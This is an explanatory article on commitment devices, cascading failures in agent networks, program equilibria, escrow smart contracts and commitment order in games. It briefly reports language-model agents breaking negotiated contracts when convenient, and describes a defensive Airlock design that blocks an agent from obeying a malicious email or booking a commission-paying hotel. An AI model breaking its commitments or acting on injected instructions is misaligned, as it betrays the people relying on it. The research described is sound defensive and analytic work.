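# Commitment mechanisms and cascading failures in networks of interacting agents

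## What commitments, networks and cascades are

A commitment mechanism is an arrangement by which an agent (a person, firm, state or piece of software) binds itself in advance, such as a contract, a deposit, a public pledge or a computer program that will run even if its owner later objects. A cascading failure is a series of breakdowns in a connected system, each causing the next. The two subjects developed largely separately. Economists and strategists have studied commitment since the 1950s, mostly between two parties, while engineers, physicists and sociologists have studied cascades in power grids, banking and crowds. The subjects overlap when many agents have promised to act if something happens, and one agent keeping its promise triggers another's.

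### Commitments and their triggers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that it either can't back out or would lose something by doing so. For example, a diner makes a commitment by leaving a deposit that the restaurant keeps if the table stays empty, but not by just saying "we'll probably come on Friday". The deposit is the commitment device, which is what binds the diner.

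A bargainer can gain by making some of their own options worse. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit doesn't help, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can work this out, and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

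The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet. It also fails if the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. Both conditions affect whether the commitment is credible, meaning that other actors believe whoever made it will go through with it. An actor can be bound without being believed, or the reverse. A buyer who keeps his bet secret is bound but gains nothing from it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of the promises that AI agents make to users, includes the line "A colleague will call you back." The customer may well believe this and wait for the call, but the agent cannot make a colleague call, because one agent cannot directly commit another.

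Many commitments take effect only if something happens. A shop that promises to match any lower price in town has made a conditional commitment, and a rival's price cut is its trigger. Threats are also conditional, and some need no binding because the person threatening would want to hit back anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that nobody would want to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A union may still want to bind itself to that strike, because making it more certain to follow a refusal makes management less likely to refuse, and the union doesn't have to strike if management gives in.

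That reasoning assumes that whoever controls the trigger wants to avoid setting it off. If it goes off by accident, or because a third party was keeping its own promise, the threat has deterred nobody, and the agent that made it has to do what it hoped never to do. Commitments that were each sensible when made can therefore together produce an outcome that none of their makers would have chosen.

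### Networks, thresholds and a line of five firms

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. On a street, the households are nodes, and a link joins any two that talk to each other. Links need not run both ways. A radio station, for example, affects its listeners far more than any listener affects the station. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, therefore treats a node's neighbours as the sources of the signals that affect its decision, wherever they are.

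The links in a network can be commitments. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents hand tasks to one another without a central manager. Each handover creates a record of the desired outcome, a condition that must hold before work starts (the trigger) and a test for whether the work is complete. An agent that needs help hands on part of its task, which creates another record. Together, the records form a graph of who owes what to whom. When one commitment ends, the agents close or release any others that existed only to support it.

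A node's threshold is the number or share of its neighbours that must act, or fail, before it does the same. *Mitigation of cascading failures in complex networks* points out that a threshold set as a number can behave quite differently from one set as a share. For example, if people adopt a new messaging app once half of their friends have it, someone with four friends needs two of them to adopt it first, while someone with forty needs twenty, so a popular person can be harder to persuade.

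A cascade is a chain of responses in which each one triggers more at other nodes. For example, when the front row at an outdoor concert stands up, the second row can no longer see and stands too. Soon everyone is standing, and nobody sees any better than before.

Suppose five firms, A to E, are in a line, and each of the last four has pledged to stop its deliveries if the firm before it stops. When A stops, B stops too because of its pledge, even though it has enough stock in its warehouse to carry on for months. C then stops because B has, D because C has, and E because D has. All five firms have stopped, although the last four had no reason to except their pledges.

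Now C changes its pledge and will stop only if both its neighbours, B and D, have stopped. A stops and B follows, as before, but C keeps working because D is still working. D will stop only if C does, so neither stops. The chain ends at B, with three firms still working.

Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can tip it, and stable if it takes more than one. When only one firm fails at first, the failure has to spread through vulnerable nodes, so one stable firm in the middle of a line is enough to stop it. C's higher threshold does not protect it when shocks arrive from both sides. If a fire closes D in the same week, E stops because D has, C stops because both its neighbours have, and all five firms are idle again.

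### Gain

Whether a cascade grows or fades depends on its gain, the average number of new responses that each response sets off. If a hundred people forward a joke, and eighty others forward it because of them, the gain is 0.8. Physicists usually call this the "branching factor". *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of newly failed nodes divided by the number that failed in the step before.

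According to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a cascade dies out if its gain is below 1 and may continue indefinitely if its gain is above 1. Because the gain is an average, even a cascade with a gain above 1 can die out if the first few nodes it reaches happen not to respond.

In the original line of five firms, the gain is exactly 1 because each stoppage causes one more until the line ends. If each stoppage instead triggered the pledges of two more firms, the number of new stoppages in each round would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. After four rounds of responses, 31 firms would have stopped, compared with five in the line.

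A cascade with a gain below 1 eventually dies out, but it can do a great deal of damage first. If it starts with *n* responses and the gain stays at *g*, the rounds are *n*, *gn*, *g*²*n* and so on, which add up to *n*/(1 − *g*) for *g* below 1. Ten initial stoppages lead to 20 in total at a gain of 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99.

An average over a whole network can also hide local damage. Xue and colleagues simulated a square grid in which every node needs a connection to the main body of the grid and depends on one particular partner within a set distance. When partners could be anywhere on the grid, the gain was about 1 at the point of collapse, higher when the initial damage was worse and lower when it was milder, as the simple rule predicts. When partners had to be fairly close, the grid collapsed even though the gain stayed well below 1 in the slow first stage. Failures had accumulated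 in one area until they left a hole, which then spread outwards.

### Actions, losses and beliefs

An action spreads along the links between the five firms, as when B stops because A stopped. Other things can spread along the same links but behave differently.

A loss spreads through a network differently from an action taken under a pledge. Suppose there are no pledges, but A owes B $100,000 and cannot pay. B has $60,000 in reserve, so it falls $40,000 short on what it owes C. C has $50,000 in reserve, absorbs the shortfall and pays D in full. Nobody in this chain decided anything, and the damage shrank at each step because B and C each absorbed part of it. In the pledge example, the action doesn't shrink as it spreads, and E, at the far end of the chain, stops as completely as A does. Extra cash would not have prevented this, because B was never short of money.

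Beliefs also spread through networks. A tells B that the port is about to close, B repeats this to C as a fact, and E eventually cancels orders because of the rumour. Unlike a loss, a belief can be checked by anyone along the chain, in this case by calling the port. Hammond and colleagues compare the way information decays in a network to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. They add that chains of AI agents also pass along instructions and goals, which can become garbled too.

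Real chains often mix these. Watts gives the example of people who know little about two restaurants and pick the one where most others are going. They form a belief from what they see others do. Similarly, D might see its suppliers stop one after another, conclude that something is badly wrong, and shut down without any pledge. To tell what kind of chain it was, an investigator has to know why each node acted, and can't work that out from the order in which they stopped.

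The order may not show that there was a chain. If a power cut closes all five firms on one morning, the closures have a common cause and none of them triggered another. Contagion, where one node's response triggers the next, can look much the same from outside. The difference matters a good deal for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues expect many of them to run on a small number of similar underlying models, so a flaw in one model could make thousands of agents fail together without any of them influencing the others.

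### The claim about AI agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. In the part on commitment and trust, Hammond and colleagues warn that a small number of agents in a complex network could trigger commitments that, without careful planning, cascade through the network and have "a far more damaging effect".

The claim is a single sentence with no model behind it. Its only citation is Xia and Conitzer (2010), *Stackelberg Voting Games*, which is about people who vote one after another, not about networks. The claim is therefore closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

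The surrounding argument makes this claim more plausible than the citation does. When an AI agent carries out a threat automatically, no human decides whether to go ahead, and Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. In the line of five firms, a manager at C might ring B, learn that there was no good reason for the stoppage and keep the lorries moving, but she can't do that if C's pledge runs as a program she cannot override. If she could override it, though, nobody would quite believe the pledge. Removing her control makes the commitment useful, but it also prevents her from stopping the response to a false trigger.

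They also expect AI to change the networks themselves. Networks may become much larger, because software is easy to copy, and much faster, because AI systems pass on information and act on it quickly. Networks may also become much denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised one.

These three changes would have different effects. A larger network puts more nodes within reach of a cascade, but size alone does not raise the gain. Greater speed need not raise it either, though it leaves less time for anyone to step in. Greater density can raise or lower the gain. Where one neighbour is enough to trigger a commitment, extra links raise the gain by triggering more responses. Where the threshold is a share of neighbours, Watts shows that one neighbour can tip a node only if the threshold is no more than 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours.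 A node that acts when a fifth of its neighbours have acted will follow a single one if it has five neighbours, but not if it has ten. So a denser network of AI agents could be more or less fragile, depending on how people write the triggers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement released with the report, acknowledged that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged. The conditions that could produce them have since become easier to find. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues connected AI agents through linked commitments, which outperformed other ways of coordinating by up to 18.7 points on task performance. This gives developers a practical reason to build more such networks. The researchers' design also helps contain failures, because when an agent breaks a commitment, the agent that delegated the task closes it and can look for a replacement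 while unaffected work continues.

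## Devices that make a commitment binding

Agents sharing out a task can work around a broken commitment, as in Nguyen and colleagues' system, but agents that don't trust each other need firmer commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies the devices that make commitments firmer by how they bind, who has to consent, and whether the commitment is conditional.

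A soft device leaves the agent free to break its commitment but adds a penalty for doing so. Schelling's house buyer can still pay $17,000, but he then loses the $5,000 he bet. A hard device removes the option, as when an invading army burns its boats. If circumstances change, only the soft device lets the agent adapt. The buyer can lose the bet and still buy the house if he learns it is worth $30,000 to him, while the army can't retreat even if the battle goes badly.

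An agent can set up a unilateral commitment device alone, while a multilateral device, such as a legal contract, needs the consent of several agents. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because the agent only has to do something hard to reverse. For example, a large store can commit to a half-built shopping centre by signing a lease, and smaller shops can then plan around that commitment.

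Conditional commitments are harder to make alone, because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Several one-sided conditional promises can still amount to a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating US state pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

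Several things can make a commitment binding. A trader with a good reputation risks losing it by cheating. A court can enforce a contract. An agent can also delegate the decision to a person or a program, with instructions the agent can't later change. A program has the added advantage that other agents may be able to read it before deciding what to do.

### A way out of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but neither has a reason to. Ann and Bob choose at the same moment, and receive these points:

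| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 0, Bob 3 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |

Ann gets one more point by defecting, whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each. Talking it over doesn't help, because both already know everything about the game. An unconditional commitment doesn't help either, because if Ann binds herself to cooperate, Bob defects and gets 3.

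Suppose instead that Ann can bind herself to cooperate if and only if Bob does. Bob now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates.

If Bob makes the same commitment, Ann's action depends on his and his depends on hers, so both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with their commitments. Other pairs of commitments are consistent with no outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

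Players can avoid circular commitments by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to their action. For example, in a divorce, each spouse may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, so neither has to know what the other will do before deciding how to act.

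In the table, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 2 points each. If one switches to a tough lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer turns aggressive, and the spouse who switched gets 1. A spouse who drops the lawyer gets 1 by fighting in person and 0 by cooperating, so neither spouse can gain by switching.

The device makes cooperation stable but does not guarantee it. If both spouses hire tough lawyers, neither gains by switching to a flexible one, because a flexible lawyer is just as aggressive against a tough opponent. The spouses can therefore stay stuck at 1 point each, even though both could hire flexible lawyers.

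### Programs that read each other

A program can replace the flexible lawyer. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each give a computer a program instead of choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit it, they get 2 each. If Bob submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, Ann's program defects and Bob gets at most 1.

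A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can do better by replacing only their own. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and says that Tennenholtz formalised it further.

Tennenholtz also proved that, in games with any number of players, programs can support any outcome the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimise their payoff. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs, the other programs choose the moves that keep that player's payoff as low as possible.

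The result assumes that the players agree on a programming language, that every program halts, and that each program can read the exact text of the others. The test requires an exact match, so both programs defect if Bob's copy contains one extra space.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that can cooperate with another program even if their code doesn't match. It cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and does what that program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move.

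Analysing an unfamiliar program is harder than comparing texts. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have made some progress. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models playing such games wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

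Reading published code more carefully doesn't help if different code runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that other parties may be unable to inspect all of a program, or that someone may modify it after they inspect it. A published program therefore binds its owner only if something else stops the owner from replacing it.

### How much commitment can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game with finitely many moves has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support every outcome in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other player can force on them. These outcomes include ones that depend on a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's result doesn't cover.

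The lottery matters in a game called fight-or-relinquish. If one player fights for a prize and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. The fair solution is to toss a coin for the 10, which is worth 5 each on average. But if the players randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both give way. The best equal result is then an average of 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability ⅝.

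The devices can simulate a coin toss that neither player can rig. Each contains a proposed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposed lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, which becomes 0.3. The lottery might give Ann the prize if the result is below 0.5 and give it to Bob otherwise. As long as Ann picks her number at random, Bob can't shift the odds by his choice of number. If he proposes a different lottery, both players fight, which is their fallback move, and Bob gets 2 instead of an average of 5.

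The proof assumes that each player's device can respond to the other's, and that players are free not to commit. Kalai and colleagues state the result for two players for simplicity, and explain how it extends to more players if those punishing a deviator can coordinate. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to games in which players have private information, and also requires that the outcome give nobody a reason to misreport what they know.

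This result shows what could be stable. The devices are mathematical constructs, and Kalai and colleagues leave open who would build real ones. They also acknowledge that the large number of possible equilibria makes it hard for players to settle on the same one. For example, an average of 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob is as stable as 5 each, and which one they reach may depend on who commits first.

An outcome that suits both players can still harm other people. Kalai and colleagues note that a promise to match any competitor's price can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. Each seller's promise removes its rivals' reason to cut prices, so customers pay more.

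### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-interested agents could learn to use a commitment device by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The environment enforces the proposals only if every agent commits; otherwise, all agents remain free to choose any action.

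The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the payoffs above reduced by 3 points. They learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when no joint commitment was in force. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with others, averaging the results over 10 training runs. Independent learners settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could agree to pay each other. A mediator that tried to maximise the total payoff came second.

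In a harder game, one agent gained 2 points and the other lost 1 whenever they chose different actions, and both scored 0 when they chose the same one, so no single round could benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns losing 1 point and gaining 2. The method also worked in a game about contributing to a shared fund, with groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. At every group size, the agents agreed to more than 99% of joint proposals, although the number of possible proposals grows exponentially with the number of agents.

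The agents learned to accept plans in which only the other agent cooperated and to refuse plans in which only they did, so they hadn't become generous. Cooperation worked because the environment enforced every agreement perfectly and without using any resources. Agents outside a simulation don't have such enforcement.

Language models seem to need enforcement too. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then broke them when it was convenient. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several remedies on six models from 2024 and 2025, using the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. They scored the results so that 0% meant everyone defecting and 100% meant everyone cooperating fully:

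| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' own past rounds only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Delegation to a mediator | 70% |
| Contracts with binding payments | 80% |

For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect. In theory each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the gap between 23% and 80% is a reason not to read too much into theorems about what is possible. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts ranging from computer code to plain language that needs interpreting, and found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could achieve more cooperation than ordinary trading.

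### An escrow contract, step by step

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers so that no single one can change it. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft standard for smart contracts through which AI agents can hire each other on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job involves a client who pays, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who judges it. For example, a client's agent might hire another agent to translate a manual for $500, and the evaluator would judge the translation.

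1. The client creates the job. At this stage the client can still cancel it.
2. The client pays $500 into the contract, which holds the money. The client can no longer withdraw it alone, but the evaluator can reject the job.
3. The provider submits the translation. Now only the evaluator can accept or reject it.
4. If the evaluator accepts, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets the money back.

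The provider can trust the payment because the client can't cancel it after seeing the work. But the contract can't check the translation and acts only on the evaluator's message, which is its data feed. If the evaluator approves gibberish, the contract pays for it. If the evaluator rejects good work, the provider isn't paid, and if the evaluator goes offline, the client gets a refund under Ethereum's specification once the job expires. According to Ethernal's *The commerce layer ERC 8183*, the standard has no procedure for disputes, so anyone who wants an appeals process has to build it separately.

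In the public forum thread on the *ERC-8183* standard, one participant had three AI models check a piece of work. Two accepted it and one found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the required threshold, so the evaluator rejected the work. Another contributor proposed that evaluators put up a deposit and lose it if they are consistently wrong. The deposit would deter bribery only if it were worth more than the bribe.

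In another post in the *ERC-8183* thread, a user asked for support for linked jobs, such as one to open an investment position and another to close it. If one job's completion released the next, a single wrong verdict could set off payments in both.

### Signed mandates and checked proofs

Escrow holds money until a condition is met. Agents that shop for people also need a way to show that they have permission to spend it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, uses signed digital documents for this. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, are to continue developing the specification.

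The buyer doesn't have to be present when the purchase happens. *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide from the payment company Worldline that uses older names for the mandates, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a limited-edition pair of trainers on release if they cost less than €250. The shopper signs once, and the release triggers the purchase. If the shop lists the wrong shoe under that name, the agent may well buy it. The signed mandate would help establish what the shopper had authorised, but only after the purchase.

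In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed a device that blocks forbidden actions before they happen. The agent works inside a closed program called the Airlock and must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only after verifying the proof. To guard against swapped code, both parties check the software that is actually running before they sign.

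In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock enforces these limits and holds a €300 fee. It blocks the agent from booking a hotel that pays the agency commission but has no qualifying rating, and from sending the passport elsewhere when a malicious email tells the agent to do so. The agency receives the fee once its agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa has been granted. The family gets the fee back if the visa is refused or 30 days pass.

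The guarantees hold even if the agent is dishonest, provided the software is correct and describes the outside world accurately. Ciliberto and colleagues proved this mathematically but have not yet measured how well the design works on real tasks. An agent may fail to find a proof in time, and then a good booking doesn't go through.

### Credibility against the chance to stop

A device that stops an agent from breaking a commitment for profit usually also stops it from escaping a commitment that was a mistake. Suppose firm C, from the line of five firms, pledges to stop delivering if B stops, and forfeits $50,000 if it breaks the pledge. Continuing is worth only $30,000 to C, so other firms can believe that it will stop. But C will also stop if B's stoppage turns out to be a clerical error, because the penalty still exceeds the gain from continuing. Cutting the penalty to $20,000 would make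 it profitable for C to continue after an error, but also after a genuine stoppage.

One response is to give the power to stop a commitment to someone who gains nothing from a breach. In an escrow contract, the evaluator holds this power, and the client's promise to pay stays credible because the client can't stop the payment. How well this works depends on the evaluator, who must be able to respond before the next commitment takes effect.

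Short commitments also limit the damage. In the basic version of Zhu and colleagues' game, an agreement covers one round, and any agent can refuse the next. But the agents could take turns only because they had committed for more than one round, so shorter commitments rule out some of the deals that make commitment worthwhile.

It also matters what happens when a device does not act, because a default that is safe for one agent can be another agent's trigger. The Airlock's default is to do nothing, which is sensible for a payment or a passport, but doing nothing was the harm in the line of five firms.

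Making an agreement binding doesn't correct one that was wrong from the start. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a family's travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Every booking could pass its check and the trip could still be useless. They suggest using AI assistants to search a draft for such outcomes before anyone signs. Today's agents may need this help. Those in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* left out contingencies that they could have written in plain language, and strict enforcement would have held them to the incomplete contracts.

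## How the order of commitments changes the outcome

A commitment can change what other agents do even if nothing ever triggers it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an example with two agents, Ann and Bob. Bob has a coin, which he can keep or give to Ann. Whoever ends up with the coin gets 1 point and the other gets nothing. If Bob keeps it, Ann can accept this or start a nuclear war that destroys them both.

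We can predict what Ann and Bob will do by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and then the one before it. If Bob keeps the coin, Ann has to choose between 0 points and a nuclear war, so she accepts the 0 points. Bob can work this out too, so he keeps the coin and gets 1 point.

If Ann can first install a program that starts the war automatically unless she gets the coin, Bob hands it over to avoid the war. Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0.

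In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) describe a commitment like Ann's as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. Before play starts, Ann removes some of her later options, leaving at least one at each of her turns. They observe that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, because an agent can always commit to nothing.

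Bob can reverse the result by committing, before Ann does, to keep the coin whatever program she installs. The program would then start the war without getting her the coin, so she doesn't install it, and Bob gets 1 again. The coin goes to whoever commits first. If they both commit without knowing what the other has done, the war starts.

### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Ann's program responds to what Bob does with the coin, while Bob's commitment responds to what she might commit to. Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if the agent can't take it back and can make it depend on the content of other agents' commitments. Smart contracts could in principle meet both conditions, because they run automatically and anyone can read them.

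The first agent to make an absolute commitment can publish a rule that punishes or rewards each commitment the others might make. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) shows how much this can be worth with the example of a row of popsicle stalls along a boardwalk. Popsicles cost nothing to make, and one is worth $1 to a customer at the first stall but loses 10% of its value at each stall further on. Without commitments, the first seller can charge only 10 cents, because the customer could walk to the next stall and get one free.

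Now the first seller publishes a contract. If any other seller commits to a price below $1, the first seller will give popsicles away. If the others all commit to $1, the first seller will charge $1 too. The other sellers can no longer win business by cutting prices, so they commit to $1, and the customer can't do better than pay the first seller $1. The contract raises every seller's price to $1 without the first seller having to give any popsicles away.

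The other sellers earn nothing whether they comply or not, so the result depends on which option they choose. The first seller could pay them a small amount to comply, or enter them in a raffle if there are too many to pay. The sellers represent the operators who add blocks of transactions to a blockchain, and the customer represents someone exchanging one currency for another. Landis and Schwartzbach judged in 2024 that the attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains gave contracts too limited a set of instructions.

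Commitments of this kind can also benefit most of the people involved. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, analysed auctions in which users bid for space in a blockchain's next block. One user's contract can secure a place for almost nothing and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain because they stop bidding against each other, while the blockchain's operators lose the fees. The attack works only when the users who value a place most don't value it far more than those in the middle.

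### Games that commitments can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if each agent's equilibrium payoff is the same no matter which agents can commit or in what order. The name comes from von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a leading firm that commits to a strategy before its rival chooses. The coin game isn't resilient, because a single commitment by Ann changes who gets the coin.

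Some games withstand one commitment but not two. Landis and Schwartzbach describe one with three agents, who might be called Ida, Jon and Kim. Ida decides who will choose a plan for all three of them. If she picks Jon, he chooses between plans 3 and 4. If she picks Kim, Kim chooses between plans 1 and 2. They rank the plans like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ida** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
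| **Jon** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Kim** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Without commitments, Jon would choose plan 3 and Kim would choose plan 2. Ida prefers plan 3, so she picks Jon. Giving any one of them the power to commit doesn't change this.

If Ida can commit first and Jon second, she can announce that she will pick Kim unless Jon commits to plan 4. Kim would choose plan 2, which Jon likes least, so he commits to plan 4, Ida's favourite.

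Kim can protect Jon and herself if she commits before Ida and Jon do. She promises to choose plan 1 if Ida makes that threat. Jon prefers plan 1 to plan 4, so he would no longer give in, and Ida would end up with plan 1. Ida therefore doesn't make the threat, and they all get plan 3.

The same promise is useless if Kim commits last, because Jon must decide whether to give in before she makes it. If he refuses and the choice comes to Kim, she has no reason to bind herself to plan 1, since she prefers plan 2. Jon can foresee this, so he gives in to Ida.

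Landis and Schwartzbach proved that if some agents can use commitments to change a game's outcome, letting one more agent commit after them can't make the game resilient again. A game that is resilient when a given number of agents can commit is therefore also resilient when fewer can, a property they call downward closure. So anyone who has shown that a contract is safe when everybody can commit doesn't have to check every smaller group.

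Checking the full group can be very hard, though. The tree of possible commitments is exponentially larger than the original game, and each extra agent who can commit enlarges it again. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that deciding whether a game is resilient is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With three agents, the problem is already NP-hard if only one can commit and the agents can't see all earlier moves. Computer scientists generally believe no fast method exists for problems this hard.

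When two agents can see every earlier move, a fast method lists the outcomes that the agent with the first commitment can force, working back from the end of the game. To force an outcome, that agent needs a threat that the other agent would like even less. In the coin game, Ann can force any outcome except the war, because she has nothing worse to threaten Bob with.

### Two escrow contracts

Small contracts are easier to check. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow designs with the same purpose and found that only one was resilient.

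In the vulnerable design, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller of a digital file first publishes a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from its contents. Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60, and each side also pays a $20 deposit. If the buyer accepts the delivery, the contract returns both deposits and pays the seller the $60. If the buyer disputes it, the contract checks the file against the fingerprint, and whoever is in the wrong loses their deposit.

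A buyer who accepts the right file gains $40. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who refuses gets the wrong file, disputes it, and receives a refund, with no gain. A buyer who complies gets the right file and loses the deposit after knowingly making a false complaint, but still gains $20, so the buyer complies.

The seller doesn't profit from this, because the seller gets $60 either way and neither party receives the buyer's lost deposit. The attack relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that an agent indifferent between two outcomes picks the one worse for others. A purely selfish seller might not bother, but a competitor trying to drive buyers away from the contract might.

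In Schwartzbach's resilient design, an outside judge settles disputes and is right more than half the time. A buyer who never gets the goods can complain and will probably win, which weakens the seller's threat not to deliver. Forcing the buyer to make a false complaint could also cost the seller money, because the judge might uphold it by mistake.

### Voting one after another

Hammond and colleagues cite Xia and Conitzer for their claim about cascades. Xia and Conitzer study people who vote in turn. Each vote is public and final, so it works as a commitment. Each voter knows the earlier votes and the later voters' preferences, and uses backward induction to decide how to vote.

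Their main theorem covers majority-consistent rules, under which an option wins if more than half the voters put it first. Under any such rule with at least five voters, some set of preferences can elect an option that all but two voters rank in their bottom two. Among 100 voters, for example, 98 could rank the winner last or second to last. The same option would lose one-to-one contests against every other option except one.

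An example with four voters shows how this can happen. Each voter names one option, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lower-numbered option.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voters 1 and 2** | c3 | c4 | c1 | c2 |
| **Voters 3 and 4** | c2 | c3 | c4 | c1 |

Voters 1 and 2 would like to vote for c3. If they do, voters 3 and 4 will vote for c2, and c2 will win the tie because it has the lower number. The same happens if voters 1 and 2 both choose c4, and if they split their votes, c2 wins outright. They can stop c2, which they like least, only by both voting for c1, which wins any tie. So they do, and c1 wins, although all four voters prefer both c3 and c4 to c1.

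The result depends on who votes first. If voters 3 and 4 vote first, they can't get c2, because voters 1 and 2 would respond by voting for c1, which would win the tie. So voters 3 and 4 settle for c3, which voters 1 and 2 like best.

An additional commitment would also prevent the bad result, even with the original order. Suppose voter 4 promises in advance to vote for c3 if voters 1 and 2 both do. Voters 1 and 2 can then safely vote for c3, which wins with three votes, and voter 4 gets their second choice instead of their last. The bad result in this example happens because voters 1 and 2 can't take back their votes and, just as much, because voter 4 can't make this promise.

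*Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that such results also depend on the voting rule. Voting in turn works perfectly well with two options. With three, an option that every voter likes less than some other option can win if ties are broken by a fixed order, as in the example, but not if they are broken at random. With four, such an option can tie for first place even when ties are broken at random.

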